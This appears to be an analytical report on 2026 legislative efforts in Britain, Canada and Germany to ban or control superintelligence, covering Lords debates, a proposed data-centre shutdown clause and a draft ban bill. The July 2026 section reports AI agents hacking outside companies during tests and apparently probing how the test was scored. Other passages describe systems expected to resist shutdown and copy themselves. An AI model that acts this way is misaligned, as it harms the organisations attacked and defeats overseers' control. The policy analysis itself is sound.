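ControlAI's German campaign page listed one supporter on 27 April 2026, Matthias David Mieves, a Social Democrat in the Bundestag. ControlAI wrote there that protecting Germans from superintelligence must be a national security priority, but in the next sentence it called on Canada to negotiate the ban. It also invited members of the House of Lords to sign and mentioned a draft bill it had presented to No. 10. It had evidently copied the text from its Canadian and British pages and not finished adapting it.

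Mieves presumably meant to support a version in which Germany negotiates. His signature is decent evidence that he worries about superintelligence but, given the state of the text, weaker evidence that he accepted the demand for a ban. His party was then the junior partner in the governing coalition, so he was not simply attacking the government from the opposition.

ControlAI appears to have briefed few lawmakers in Germany. In March 2026 Andrea wrote that it had briefed more than 100 in Canada and Germany together, up from about 50 two months earlier. By May, Buteau's count for Canada alone was near 100.

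A national ban would also be legally harder in Germany than in Britain or Canada. The preamble to the EU's AI Act rules out national restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems unless the Act allows them. Governments keep their powers over national security and might try to defend a ban on those grounds, but companies could challenge it in court. Members of the Irish, Dutch, French and Italian parliaments face the same problem. They would probably achieve more by pressing their ministers to support a treaty or a change in EU law than by bringing a bill like Sobel's.

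### Endorsements by country

In the table, "not checked" means that the cell is no evidence either way. The British row is there for comparison.

| Country | Text and date | Demand | Signatories | Parties | Legislative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | ControlAI's Canadian statement, spring 2026 | International agreement to prohibit superintelligence | 16 named by 19 June; about 36 counting every Bloc MP | Liberal, Conservative, Bloc Québécois, an independent MP and several Senate groups | No motion or bill found |
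| Germany | ControlAI's German statement, April 2026 | International prohibition, but addressed to Canada | 1 on 27 April; later list not checked | Social Democrat | Not checked |
| United Kingdom | ControlAI's campaign statement, from late 2024 | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | More than 125, by the campaign's own count | Eight parties in the Commons, and peers | No law |
| Ireland, the Netherlands, France, Italy, Australia, New Zealand, Japan | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
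| Inter-Parliamentary Union and Council of Europe assembly (joint endorsements) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

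## January to August 2026: debates in Westminster and a proposed emergency shutdown power

ControlAI's supporters in Canada and Germany had signed a demand but had no bill to attach it to. In March 2026, after a winter of questioning ministers in the House of Lords, supporters in Britain found a government cyber security bill to which they could attach a demand.

### Ministers' answers in late 2025

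Ministers already had a standard reply by late 2025. In October a parliamentarian asked which powers the government was considering over superintelligent AI that threatened national security. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd answered on 12 November without naming any powers. She said the government took the possibility of such systems seriously and that existing laws, such as those on data protection, competition and equality, already applied to AI.

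According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan opened his 3 December answer the same way, then said that AISI's job was to build up evidence about risks such as loss of control over autonomous systems. In another exchange published by Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords that AISI's findings would inform existing regulators.

None of the laws Lloyd listed requires a company to show that it can control a powerful model, though data protection law can punish a company that misuses people's records and the medicines regulator can reject an unsafe diagnostic tool. Lloyd partly conceded this when she said that the most advanced systems posed "distinct opportunities and risks".

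### Lord Fairfax's debate on 8 January

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first Lords debate of the year with a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5. McCallum had said in his annual lecture that autonomous AI systems "may evade human oversight and control". Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it. He feared that only about five years might remain to act.

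Eleven other peers spoke before the minister, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Fairfax, Goldsmith, Camrose, Kidron and Clement-Jones all appear on ControlAI's list, so at least five of the 12 peers had signed the campaign statement by May.

Only Goldsmith joined Fairfax in explicitly asking for a prohibition. He said that many people in the room had already called for one. If he meant signatories of the campaign statement, he was mistaken, because it asks only for regulation. He may have been thinking of the Future of Life Institute's text. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, agreed with almost everything Fairfax had said, though she thought his figure of five years was optimistic. However, she asked for legislation.

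Most of the others wanted rules of some kind. Clement-Jones asked for binding legislation with clear mandates. Kidron wanted more power and autonomy for AISI, but the danger she stressed was Britain's dependence on American technology it could neither inspect nor stop using. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, argued that companies could not plan while the government kept promising regulation without producing it. Camrose, speaking for the opposition, thought national rules could not work alone and that governments first needed an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence.

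Baroness Harding, another Conservative, proposed a model from the 1980s, when a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists should not experiment on human embryos more than 14 days old. At the time, embryos could survive in a laboratory for only a couple of days. Harding wanted ethicists and social scientists to decide what AI should be allowed to do before it became capable of doing it. Her example supports setting limits in advance, but Warnock's committee allowed research up to the limit, so supporters of licensing can cite it as easily as supporters of a ban.

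Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, was the one sceptic. She saw "a great deal of hype" and worried more about people relying on AI that needed electricity and clean data, and treating its judgements as infallible.

Lord Leong, a government whip, replied that McCallum's warning was about responsibility rather than panic or science fiction. He repeated that regulators should deal with most AI where people use it. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave the developers of general models "a free pass". Leong said the government was still working out whether to regulate the infrastructure, the data or the models, and he thought it would be very difficult to write one bill that covered everything. That difficulty is a reasonable objection to a general AI law like the EU's, but the campaign statement asks for rules on only the most powerful systems, which is a narrower task.

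Leong told Kidron that US companies were the main providers of the most advanced models. The government had therefore signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere to secure access to their technology and some influence over it. Ministers who depend on companies for access may be slow to threaten them with legislation.

### Lord Hunt's debate on 29 January

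Three weeks later Hunt asked for plans for an international moratorium. This question was more specific, so more peers took a definite position. Ten speakers, including Hunt, spoke before the minister, according to Parallel Parliament. Five wanted a moratorium or prohibition, four argued against one, and Neville-Jones wanted one but thought it impossible for now.

Support did not closely match who had signed the campaign statement. Hunt and Clement-Jones had signed it, but Strasburger, who is not on ControlAI's May list, called a moratorium with binding international regulation "our only hope". The Bishop of Hereford said an international moratorium was the only safe way forward until engineers could give machines wisdom and love as well as intelligence. Foster wanted ministers to declare extinction risk a national security priority. She also mentioned a declaration calling for common rules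 on AI, made by delegates at a Kuala Lumpur conference linked to the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association.

Supporters of a moratorium had to show that rival countries could agree to one. Hunt pointed to nuclear arms control in the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on substances that damage the ozone layer, and said every country had signed it within two years, but the treaty did not gain universal ratification until 2009. It remains a good example of fast cooperation among the main producers. However, companies could stay in business by replacing ozone-damaging chemicals with others, and a company that aims to build superintelligence has no such substitute.

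Strasburger also said that in a 2022 survey most AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. He seems to have meant the survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which slightly under half (48%) gave that answer and the median estimate was 5%. Those numbers are still alarming, and his argument that nobody would accept a 1% risk in aviation doesn't depend on the higher figure.

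Tarassenko, Patel, Markham and Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, opposed a moratorium. Stevenson hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence, because curiosity was part of human nature. All four still wanted ministers to do more. Tarassenko and Patel asked for new regulation, and Stevenson doubted Ofcom, the communications regulator, could take on advanced AI when it was already struggling with online safety. Markham wanted heavy spending on monitoring and on research into "kill switches", which Britain could then offer to the world. The House was divided on a moratorium, but no peer outside the government argued that the existing arrangements were enough.

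Lloyd, the minister who replied, did not say whether the government would consult on giving AISI legal powers, as Tarassenko had asked. She mainly argued that Britain would be safest if it led in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). A country with its own AI industry probably has more influence over international rules. But if every government reasons this way, each has a motive to speed up, the problem Hunt had described among the companies.

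On 3 February, Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence and how it would affect the country. Leong said some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security. He said the government would legislate "where necessary", but carefully, to avoid stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). New laws often take a year or two to pass and longer to come into force, so a government that took the 2030 estimate seriously would have little time to wait for proof.

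MPs gave the subject less time. The Backbench Business Committee had approved a Westminster Hall debate on advanced AI, but it is not known to have taken place by the end of August, unless lgonza meant the one Mohamed had opened in December 2025. Sobel raised AI in Westminster Hall on 2 June, in a debate about national emergencies. He named two kinds of emergency that needed long-term planning, "climate and nature, and artificial intelligence and data centres", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026).

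### New clause 12

In January Goldsmith asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. In March, with ControlAI's help, Sobel proposed making them a legal requirement through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates 2018 rules on protecting the computer systems behind essential services such as energy, water and health, and extends those rules to larger data centres.

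His amendment, new clause 12, would allow a secretary of state to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems running in it, during an "AI security or operational emergency". The text is in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Someone or something has compromised the security or operation of a computer system covered by the rules.
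- An AI system used or deployed by a data centre caused this or contributed to it, whether or not it was acting autonomously.
- The compromise is reasonably likely to cause or contribute to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

A criminal gang using an ordinary AI model to attack the electricity grid could meet this definition. An MP could therefore support the clause without believing that superintelligence is possible.

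Within seven days of issuing an order, the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons, then take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in both Houses. The company could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or award compensation. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they would need to report on the incident and fix its causes before restarting.

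These preparations are probably the most useful part of the proposal. A minister may have the legal power to close a data centre, but the power would be of little use in an emergency if nobody on site knew how to close it safely or whether the order was genuine.

The clause would have allowed, but not required, ministers to create the power later through regulations. Either way, they would have had to report to Parliament every six months on what might cause an AI emergency.

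Superintelligence is mentioned only in the list of subjects for those reports. One item covers AI that could escape human control and threaten national and international security on its own, and gives systems "described as" superintelligent as an example. ControlAI says this defines superintelligence and could be the first legal definition of it. That is a generous reading, because the wording makes superintelligent systems one example of a wider group, and the shutdown power does not depend on it.

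Eleven MPs added their names to Sobel's. The seven Labour MPs were Chris Bloore, Dawn Butler, Neil Duncan-Jordan, Brian Leishman, John McDonnell, Samantha Niblett and John Whitby. The others were the Conservatives George Freeman, a former science minister, and Sir Desmond Swayne, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, and the independent Iqbal Mohamed. Labour had suspended four of its MPs who signed the campaign statement, and three of them (Duncan-Jordan, Leishman and McDonnell) also backed the clause, so the clause relied more heavily on habitual rebels than the statement did. No Liberal Democrat MP had joined by 3 June.

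### The clause in the Commons

MPs debated new clause 12 in the Commons on 16 June, along with more than a dozen other new clauses on subjects from food supply to Chinese-made components. Sobel had waited two hours to speak, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

MPs never voted on his clause. They voted on three other proposals and rejected them all, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The closest vote was on a proposal from Sir Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, about sharing information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial. It lost by 246 to 162, so a clause with 12 names on it had little chance. The bill then passed without a vote. Because there was no vote on the clause, other signatories of the campaign statement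 did not have to choose between the campaign and their whips.

The government argued against a separate switch and offered other emergency powers instead. When the bill reached the Lords, the minister said that ministers had no emergency power under the existing rules and that the bill would provide one. It would let them direct regulators and regulated organisations when national security was under threat, for instance by ordering a company to remove an intruder from its network. According to Westminster Brief, the minister called these powers "essential last-resort levers", a name close to the one Sobel had given his own proposal.

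The bill's power might extend to closing a data centre, since larger ones would be regulated. It is less clear whether the power would apply to an AI company, and the minister's summary included nothing like Sobel's compulsory equipment and drills. The Earl of Effingham, for the Conservatives, complained that AI did not appear to feature in the bill. *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reported that others in the debate on 14 July said the bill had an "AI-shaped hole".

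Ministers also cited AISI in their defence. Narayan told MPs on 20 May that it was one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the leading companies before they released models, including Anthropic over Mythos (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026)). AISI may have worked with every company before some releases, but it did not do so before every release, since Google gave it Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model.

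### The attacks of July 2026

The peers did not yet know that AI agents belonging to OpenAI had just attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. Sobel's article for PoliticsHome centred on the OpenAI attack, which he called an "early warning shot" and the first known case of an AI system hacking another company autonomously, though Anthropic's earliest case may have come before it. He asked the Lords to take up his shutdown power in the autumn and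 said he would bring a bill in September to ban superintelligence.

### The Lords amendments

The Hugging Face attack exposed a weakness in new clause 12. Under its definitions, an AI system is "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in the UK, or the providers of essential services, can use it. If an unreleased model being tested in a British data centre broke out and attacked a hospital, the minister could not use the power, because the model would not count as "used or deployed".

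Clement-Jones and Kidron tabled a revised version in the Lords that closes most of this gap and adds a penalty. It appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 21 August.

| | New clause 12 in the Commons | Lords version |
|---|---|---|
| What a minister could shut down | Data centres, or AI systems available through them | Data centres, or AI systems available on a substantial scale |
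| Which AI could cause an "emergency" | Only systems already available to many people in the UK or to essential services | Also any system operating from a data centre |
| Who would have to prepare | Data centre operators | Data centre operators and AI providers |
| Maximum penalty | Not stated | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Superintelligence | One subject of the six-monthly reports | The same |

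In the hospital example, the minister could now close the data centre but still couldn't order the company to switch off only the unreleased model.

Kidron also tabled her own, more ambitious clause, which would require developers of certain AI products to show that those products could not cross "red lines". These include evading shutdown, copying or improving themselves in dangerous ways, attacking critical infrastructure, and helping terrorists or hostile states build weapons of mass destruction. AISI would have to assess and approve each product before anyone could offer it in the UK.

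This clause is much closer to the campaign statement than a shutdown power is, because it would turn AISI from a voluntary tester into a licensing authority. It would also be hard to satisfy. Tests can show that a model has done something dangerous but can't prove that it never will, so AISI would have to refuse almost everything or accept less than the clause requires. Kidron's clause covers only products that count as "relevant digital services", and she tabled another amendment to find out whether chatbots do. Peers often table such amendments to make a minister explain the law rather than to change it.

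TechRadar reported on Clement-Jones's proposal in September. The Lords are not known to have adopted it, or Kidron's red lines.

### Models that run abroad

The most obvious practical objection to a British shutdown power is that the most advanced models come mainly from American companies, which can run them anywhere. Switching off a data centre in Slough would not stop a model in Virginia from attacking British hospitals.

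Supporters have several replies. Sobel told the Commons that Greater London was Europe's largest market for data centres and that the government could regulate them because they were in Britain. Ministers are also encouraging companies to build more of them, so the power would cover more AI each year. The Lords version would go further by placing duties on any company that provides AI to many people in Britain, wherever its computers are. A minister could then order a foreign company to withdraw a chatbot that was damaging its British customers' systems. That would not help against an AI that had no British customers and broke into British systems from abroad, and British courts would struggle to punish a company with no staff or property in the country.

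Sobel's better answer is that other governments could have the same power. In his article he welcomed the news that US lawmakers were considering a shutdown power. If the US could shut down dangerous systems on its territory, Britain would cover the data centres in Britain and ask Washington to act on the rest.

Shutting down a data centre that serves many customers might also cause the kind of serious disruption the power is meant to prevent. The minister told the Lords that data centres hold NHS patient records and run financial systems. The option of switching off only the AI systems reduces this problem when operators can separate them from everything else, which is one reason to make operators practise.

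The power would be least effective against superintelligence. Sobel expects a superintelligent system to resist shutdown and copy itself, and Fairfax said in January that such systems "would not allow us to pull the plug out". If they are right, a minister would have to act before anyone built one, but under new clause 12 a minister could act only after an attack had begun. Sobel acknowledged that the power had limits, and argued that the "deeper problem" called for the ban he introduced in September.

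## September to November 2026: the bill to prohibit superintelligence

Sobel had been calling for a ban since at least December 2025, when he proposed one in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). He suggested that the government use the AI law Labour had promised to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal and set up a system to monitor developers. His plan went beyond the manifesto, but it would have let ministers claim to have kept their promise. They did not take it up, and nine months later Sobel presented his own bill.

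### How the bill reached the Commons

ControlAI wrote the text. According to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI had support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer who used to draft bills for the government, and saw a ban in Britain as a first step towards an international agreement. It published the draft on 7 September 2026 (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026), and Sobel presented his bill the next day. He had written over the summer that the bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep" (Sobel).

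The Ten Minute Rule gave Sobel a good slot. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) shows that he spoke on a Tuesday, when far more MPs are around than on a Friday, after Treasury questions, an urgent question about the Falkland Islands and two ministerial statements. An MP can list up to eleven colleagues as supporters of such a bill, and one opponent may make a short speech and force a vote. It is unclear who Sobel's co-sponsors were or whether anyone spoke against him. The Commons must have given him leave to introduce the bill, because it then had a date for second reading.

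Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the bill had "cross-party support" and was the first in the world to prohibit superintelligence. The claim of cross-party support is plausible, since MPs from several parties had backed Sobel's shutdown clause. The bill seems to have been first, though only by about two weeks. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covered the British and US bills together on 8 September, but according to The Standard, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar did not formally introduce theirs until 23 and 24 September.

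Parliament is not known to have printed the bill's text. According to Parallel Parliament, an MP can present a bill with only a title and a short summary, and the full text may come later or not at all. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons described ControlAI's draft as the bill Sobel introduced, and he probably meant to introduce that draft. But Parliament's calendar lists his bill as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, while the draft is titled the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, so the two may differ. The draft is the only detailed guide to the ban he wants.

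### Superintelligence and its precursors

ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence by the threat it poses to the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police, so a system could meet the definition without having harmed anyone.

The draft also covers precursors, the things that bring superintelligence closer, because a government that waited for superintelligence itself would probably act too late. The Home Secretary, whom the draft puts in charge, would have to specify the precursors in regulations, which are rules that ministers make under an existing Act.

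One precursor is compute, the capacity of chips designed to run AI, which the draft calls a "resource". The draft also lists four "skills", abilities in an AI system that suggest superintelligence is getting nearer. These are breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons or armed robots. A system has one of these skills only if it can use it without meaningful human direction. The last category is "accelerants", research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely if achieved. The draft names one, the automation of AI research, which could start the self-improvement cycle that Leahy described to Canadian MPs.

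The Home Secretary could add to each of these lists later.

### The offences

Clause 7 makes it an offence to intentionally do something designed to develop superintelligence or make its development easier. This includes deliberately trying to improve one of the four skills and working towards an accelerant. Developers could not defend themselves by showing that they meant to do good, followed a voluntary code, or did the work as a sideline to other research.

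The same clause covers recklessness. Developers are reckless if there is a substantial risk that their work could lead to superintelligence and they ignore it, or carry on where a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped. If the work materially improved one of the four skills, the court presumes that the risk was substantial. If the developer also ignored precautions that the Home Secretary had prescribed, that is normally enough to prove recklessness.

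Courts would also consider any extra precautions a developer took, but only those meant to prevent superintelligence from being built. A plan to keep the finished system under tight control would not be a defence. AI companies might well want to use that defence, because much of their safety research is about controlling very capable systems once they exist.

| Offence or failure | Clause | Maximum for individuals | Maximum for companies |
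|---|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly | 7 | Life imprisonment | The greater of £18 million and 10% of worldwide turnover, plus daily fines |
| Deploying or operating superintelligence | 9 | Life imprisonment | The same |
| Intentionally working towards an accelerant | 14 | Life imprisonment | The same |
| Ignoring prescribed precautions | 13 | A fine, which the Home Secretary would set | The same |
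| Hiding or falsifying information | 19 | Two years in prison, a fine, or both | A fine |
| Obstructing inspectors or disobeying official notices | 30 | Two years in prison, a fine, or both | A fine |
| Failing to monitor compute | 12 | A civil penalty in proportion to the failure | The same |

The top fine for companies matches the maximum in the Online Safety Act 2023. As a share of turnover, it is more than three times what the EU can impose on developers of the most powerful models. The US bill is milder for individuals, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, but harsher for companies, which would face what the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders' office calls "the corporate death penalty".

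Under clause 22, anyone who is partly responsible for a company's offence, or who takes part in the activities behind it, commits the same offence, including the company's employees. To avoid conviction, they must show that they did not intend to take part in such work, could not reasonably have known about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer could probably meet these tests more easily than a director, and the draft requires judges to consider how much control an offender had when sentencing.

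### Monitoring and inspection

The Home Secretary could designate suppliers of compute, starting with the largest, and put them on a public register. Designated suppliers would have to record who uses their chips, how much capacity each customer gets and, as far as they know, what for, and send regular returns to the government. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of breaking the law. Banks already follow similar rules on money laundering.

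The draft would require developers to take precautions against improving the four skills by filtering their training data, not rewarding a model for dangerous behaviour, and watching for general abilities that might make it better at, say, hacking. Before making these rules, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament in writing what threats they address, why they should work and why they go no further than necessary. The Home Secretary would then have to review that explanation at least every six months.

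Inspectors could enter business premises and test a company's AI systems without letting the company watch. This would give the state the power of access that AISI lacks. The secrecy is sensible, because a company that knew the tests could train its model to pass them. The draft doesn't say that AISI would carry out the inspections, but it lets the Home Secretary delegate enforcement to a public body.

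The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop an activity. A suspension notice would require a reasonable belief that someone has broken the law, is breaking it or is likely to. An emergency direction could be issued without that belief when one of the four skills is approaching a level that threatens national security. It would last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it. Unlike Sobel's shutdown clause, it would let a minister act before an attack began, which suits the danger he describes much better. The draft has fewer safeguards, though, because companies would have no special right of appeal against a notice or direction, only ordinary judicial review.

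### The international duty

Clause 32 would oblige the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with inspections and measures to press reluctant countries to join. The government would have to host or co-host a ministerial meeting on the subject at least twice a year and work with its Five Eyes intelligence partners (the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). It could choose which other governments to talk to, so the draft does not require talks with China.

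The duty is only to try to get other countries to agree, because a minister cannot guarantee that they will. Parliament could check the effort through an annual report. Ministers would also have to plan for superintelligence appearing in Britain or abroad, include the armed forces, the police and the intelligence services in those plans, and hold exercises every six months. This clause may be the most useful in the draft for anyone who doubts that a treaty is possible, and it would not restrict any company.

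### A worked example

Suppose an AI company with a worldwide turnover of £50 billion does its main research in London. It uses one of its models to design a better successor. The model chooses which training methods to try, runs the experiments and uses the results to plan the next round. A researcher reads a summary at the end of the month but doesn't approve any of the work beforehand.

This fits the draft's description of automated AI research, because the AI is doing a substantial part of the work, it decides on methods, and no person specified or approved those methods before each important stage. But the company might not be committing an offence even if Parliament had passed the draft unchanged.

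The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, the formal step that makes a bill law. Even then, automated research would count as an accelerant only once the Home Secretary had specified it in regulations. The draft says the Home Secretary "must" do so but sets no deadline, although it sets a six-month deadline for the rules protecting whistle-blowers. A minister who disliked the ban could delay the regulations, and someone might have to go to court to get them made.

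In the meantime prosecutors could bring charges under the general offence of recklessly making superintelligence easier to develop, which needs no regulations. They would have to prove the substantial risk unaided, because the rules that would help them do so depend on skills and precautions that the Home Secretary must also specify first. The jury would have to be sure that a company's research had brought superintelligence closer, and expert witnesses would disagree about that.

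If the company carried on once the regulations existed, it could be fined up to 10% of its £50 billion annual turnover, or £5 billion. Each day the activity continued would count as a fresh offence, and the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The company takes about £137 million a day, so the daily fine could reach about £6.8 million, or £2.5 billion over a year. On a conviction for developing superintelligence, which includes working towards an accelerant, the court would also have to confiscate the relevant models, data and computers and have them destroyed unless investigators needed them. A company whose main asset is its models might fear that more than the fine. The executives who approved the project could go to prison for life.

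The company could apparently avoid the prohibition cheaply by paying a researcher to approve each stage in advance. For the four skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such rule for automated research. The project might therefore be legal even if the researcher signed off plans without understanding them and the AI still made all the real decisions. Copying the rule from clause 5 into clause 6 would prevent this.

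### Is the definition too vague?

People need to know in advance what could send them to prison for life, but the definition of superintelligence gives them little guidance. It isn't clear whether a system must be able to defeat all four of the listed authorities or just one. "Circumvent" is also too easy to satisfy, because many criminals circumvent the police. The list leaves out Parliament and the courts, so a system that could subvert judges but nobody else might not qualify.

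Supporters could reply that other definitions are no easier to apply. Mondaq notes that the draft defines superintelligence "by its outcomes". A jury can probably understand damage to national security better than a comparison with human intelligence. Miotti's own description, "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems powerful enough to outcompete humanity", would be much harder to prove in court.

The reply works fairly well for someone who sets out to build a system that could overpower the state, since that person knows what they are doing. It works less well for recklessness, because a company would have to judge how close its research came to a line nobody can locate. The precursor rules are meant to help by giving companies something they can measure, such as a model's skill at hacking, but this moves the difficulty to the precursors, which are broad.

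### Would it catch ordinary research?

The draft is broader than Miotti's statement that the ban "is not about AI in general" suggests. A London investment firm might train a model to manage money without supervision, or a security company might train one to break into its customers' networks and find weaknesses before criminals do. If these systems worked without meaningful human direction, improving them would mean improving a precursor skill, which clause 7 treats as helping to develop superintelligence. A good purpose would not be a defence. The clause also binds the Crown, so the British intelligence services could not build a better autonomous hacking system.

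Both companies could stay within the law by keeping people in charge of the important steps. Prosecutors are also unlikely to seek a life sentence for a trading program. But a law that depends on prosecutors' good sense leaves companies unsure what is legal, and some would stop harmless work to be safe.

Developers of general models face a larger problem, because a model that is better at programming is usually also better at hacking. If a new model improved at one of the four skills by accident, the court would presume a substantial risk, and the company would need to show that it had acted reasonably. Following the prescribed precautions would help. But the Home Secretary might find that no precautions could prevent such improvements while models kept getting more capable in general. The precautions would then have to be weak, or the rules would stop most development of the most advanced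 models in Britain.

ControlAI might accept that result, since it believes those models lead towards superintelligence. Some signatories of its campaign statement, such as Camrose, might not. The draft also goes much further than a peer who wanted only licensing had agreed to.

### Too much power for ministers?

The bill's provisions on compute, skills, accelerants, precautions and fines for ignoring those precautions all depend on regulations. By default, these regulations would take effect unless either House voted them down, which Parliament almost never does. MPs who voted for the bill would be approving a ban whose practical scope a minister would decide afterwards.

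There are good reasons to leave details to regulations, since AI changes faster than Parliament can pass Acts and a list of dangerous skills from 2026 might look incomplete two years later. ControlAI also included some limits. New skills would need a vote in both Houses, and MPs could examine the explanation that must accompany the precautions.

A minister who did too little would be harder to deal with. The government opposed the bill when Sobel presented it, and a later government that inherited the Act without wanting it could write narrow regulations or delay them. The draft would be stronger if the Act itself named compute, the four skills and automated research, and regulations could only add to them.

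### What could one country achieve?

Under clause 38, an offence requires activity in the UK, so a company that trained a dangerous model entirely abroad would not commit one. The shutdown power has the same gap.

ControlAI agrees that a national ban isn't enough. Miotti wrote that superintelligence developed anywhere threatens every country, and that an American ban would need an international policy alongside it. The British draft includes a duty to seek a treaty. The domestic ban would still matter because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and other leading developers have offices there. It would also cover someone in California who directed prohibited research in London.

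The more difficult problem is that companies could leave. Moving only their computers abroad might not be enough to avoid liability, because activity counts as taking place in the UK if a substantial part of its "technical, computational, operational or organisational steps" happens there. A company whose researchers and managers stayed in London could still be liable. It would have to move their jobs too, which are the ones a government would least like to lose. Ministers would also have less influence over a company that had left.

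By Miotti's argument, Britain would be no safer if a company left and built superintelligence elsewhere. The ban would help only if it kept British research from contributing to superintelligence or persuaded other countries to pass similar laws. Britain has sometimes led other countries successfully, as with the Climate Change Act. But a country that cuts its emissions alone still reduces the world's total a little, whereas Britain would be as exposed as before to a superintelligent system built abroad.

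ControlAI could have reduced this problem by making the ban depend on what other countries do. For example, the duty to seek a treaty could have come into force at once, and the offences only when the US or the EU had passed something similar. Lord Markham, who disliked the idea of a one-sided moratorium, might have found that easier to accept. The draft instead brings the whole bill into force three months after royal assent. Campaigners who expect superintelligence by 2030 would say there is no time to wait for others. Their position is consistent, but it means accepting the disadvantages of acting first without knowing whether anyone will follow.

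### Drafting mistakes

The draft contains several wrong cross-references. Most are harmless. Clause 18 sets the penalties for an offence under "section 14(1)", but clause 14 has no subsections, and clause 34 refers to the wrong clause for the meaning of "reporting period". Three others would matter if Parliament passed the text unchanged:

- Clause 20 fines people who are guilty of an offence under section 13(7). That subsection only tells the Home Secretary to review a document. The offence of ignoring the precautions is in 13(9), so read literally the draft has no penalty for it.
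- Clause 6 should require both Houses to approve any new accelerant, but it refers to the wrong subsection. Read literally, a minister could create a new crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment without a vote.
- Clause 24 offers whistle-blowers immunity from prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4. The main offences are in Parts 2 and 3, so an engineer who reported a secret superintelligence project might not be immune from prosecution for working on it.

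The offences would start after three months, but the rules protecting whistle-blowers and companies that report their own accidents could take six months. A minister could avoid the gap by making those rules early.

Courts sometimes correct obvious drafting errors, though they are more cautious when someone's liberty depends on the correction. A committee of MPs would probably catch all of these errors in the normal course of a bill. The errors suggest that ControlAI finished the draft in a hurry. ControlAI acknowledges Greenberg's support but does not say whether he checked the final version.

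### The second reading that did not happen

Sobel's bill was listed for second reading on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it twelfth of 28 private members' bills that day. Bills on housing, cancer, coastal health services and gambling were at the front, and five of the eleven ahead of it belonged to one Conservative MP. The Commons sits for only five hours on a Friday, and a single contested bill can use most of that time.

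MPs do not appear to have debated Sobel's bill on 13 November. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Either someone objected to the bill or it had already moved to another day, and its new date is unclear. The bill had therefore not passed its second reading, and no MP had voted for or against a ban on superintelligence.

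After 13 November, the session had nine Fridays left for private members' bills, the last on 19 March 2027, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 8th June 2026* (2026). The later Fridays are less useful to Sobel because, from the eighth of the session's 13 Fridays (29 January), bills that have already passed their second reading go first. If his bill has not become law when the session ends, it lapses, and he or another MP would have to start again.

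Lake had already signed the campaign statement and backed the shutdown clause. According to Davies, Lake planned to ask the government to restrict "runaway machine intelligence", regulate the most powerful systems and use its G20 presidency to lead international cooperation. A request for restrictions is milder than Sobel's ban, and many more signatories could agree to it. However, Lake's debate could not move the bill forward.

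### One MP's bill

Sobel sponsored both of the campaign's proposals in the Commons, the shutdown clause and the ban. ControlAI had written that "lawmakers" would introduce its draft, but he alone presented it. A bill needs only one presenter, so this doesn't show that other signatories oppose a ban. But it makes the bill vulnerable to changes in his career. As a minister, he would have to drop it if the government opposed it.

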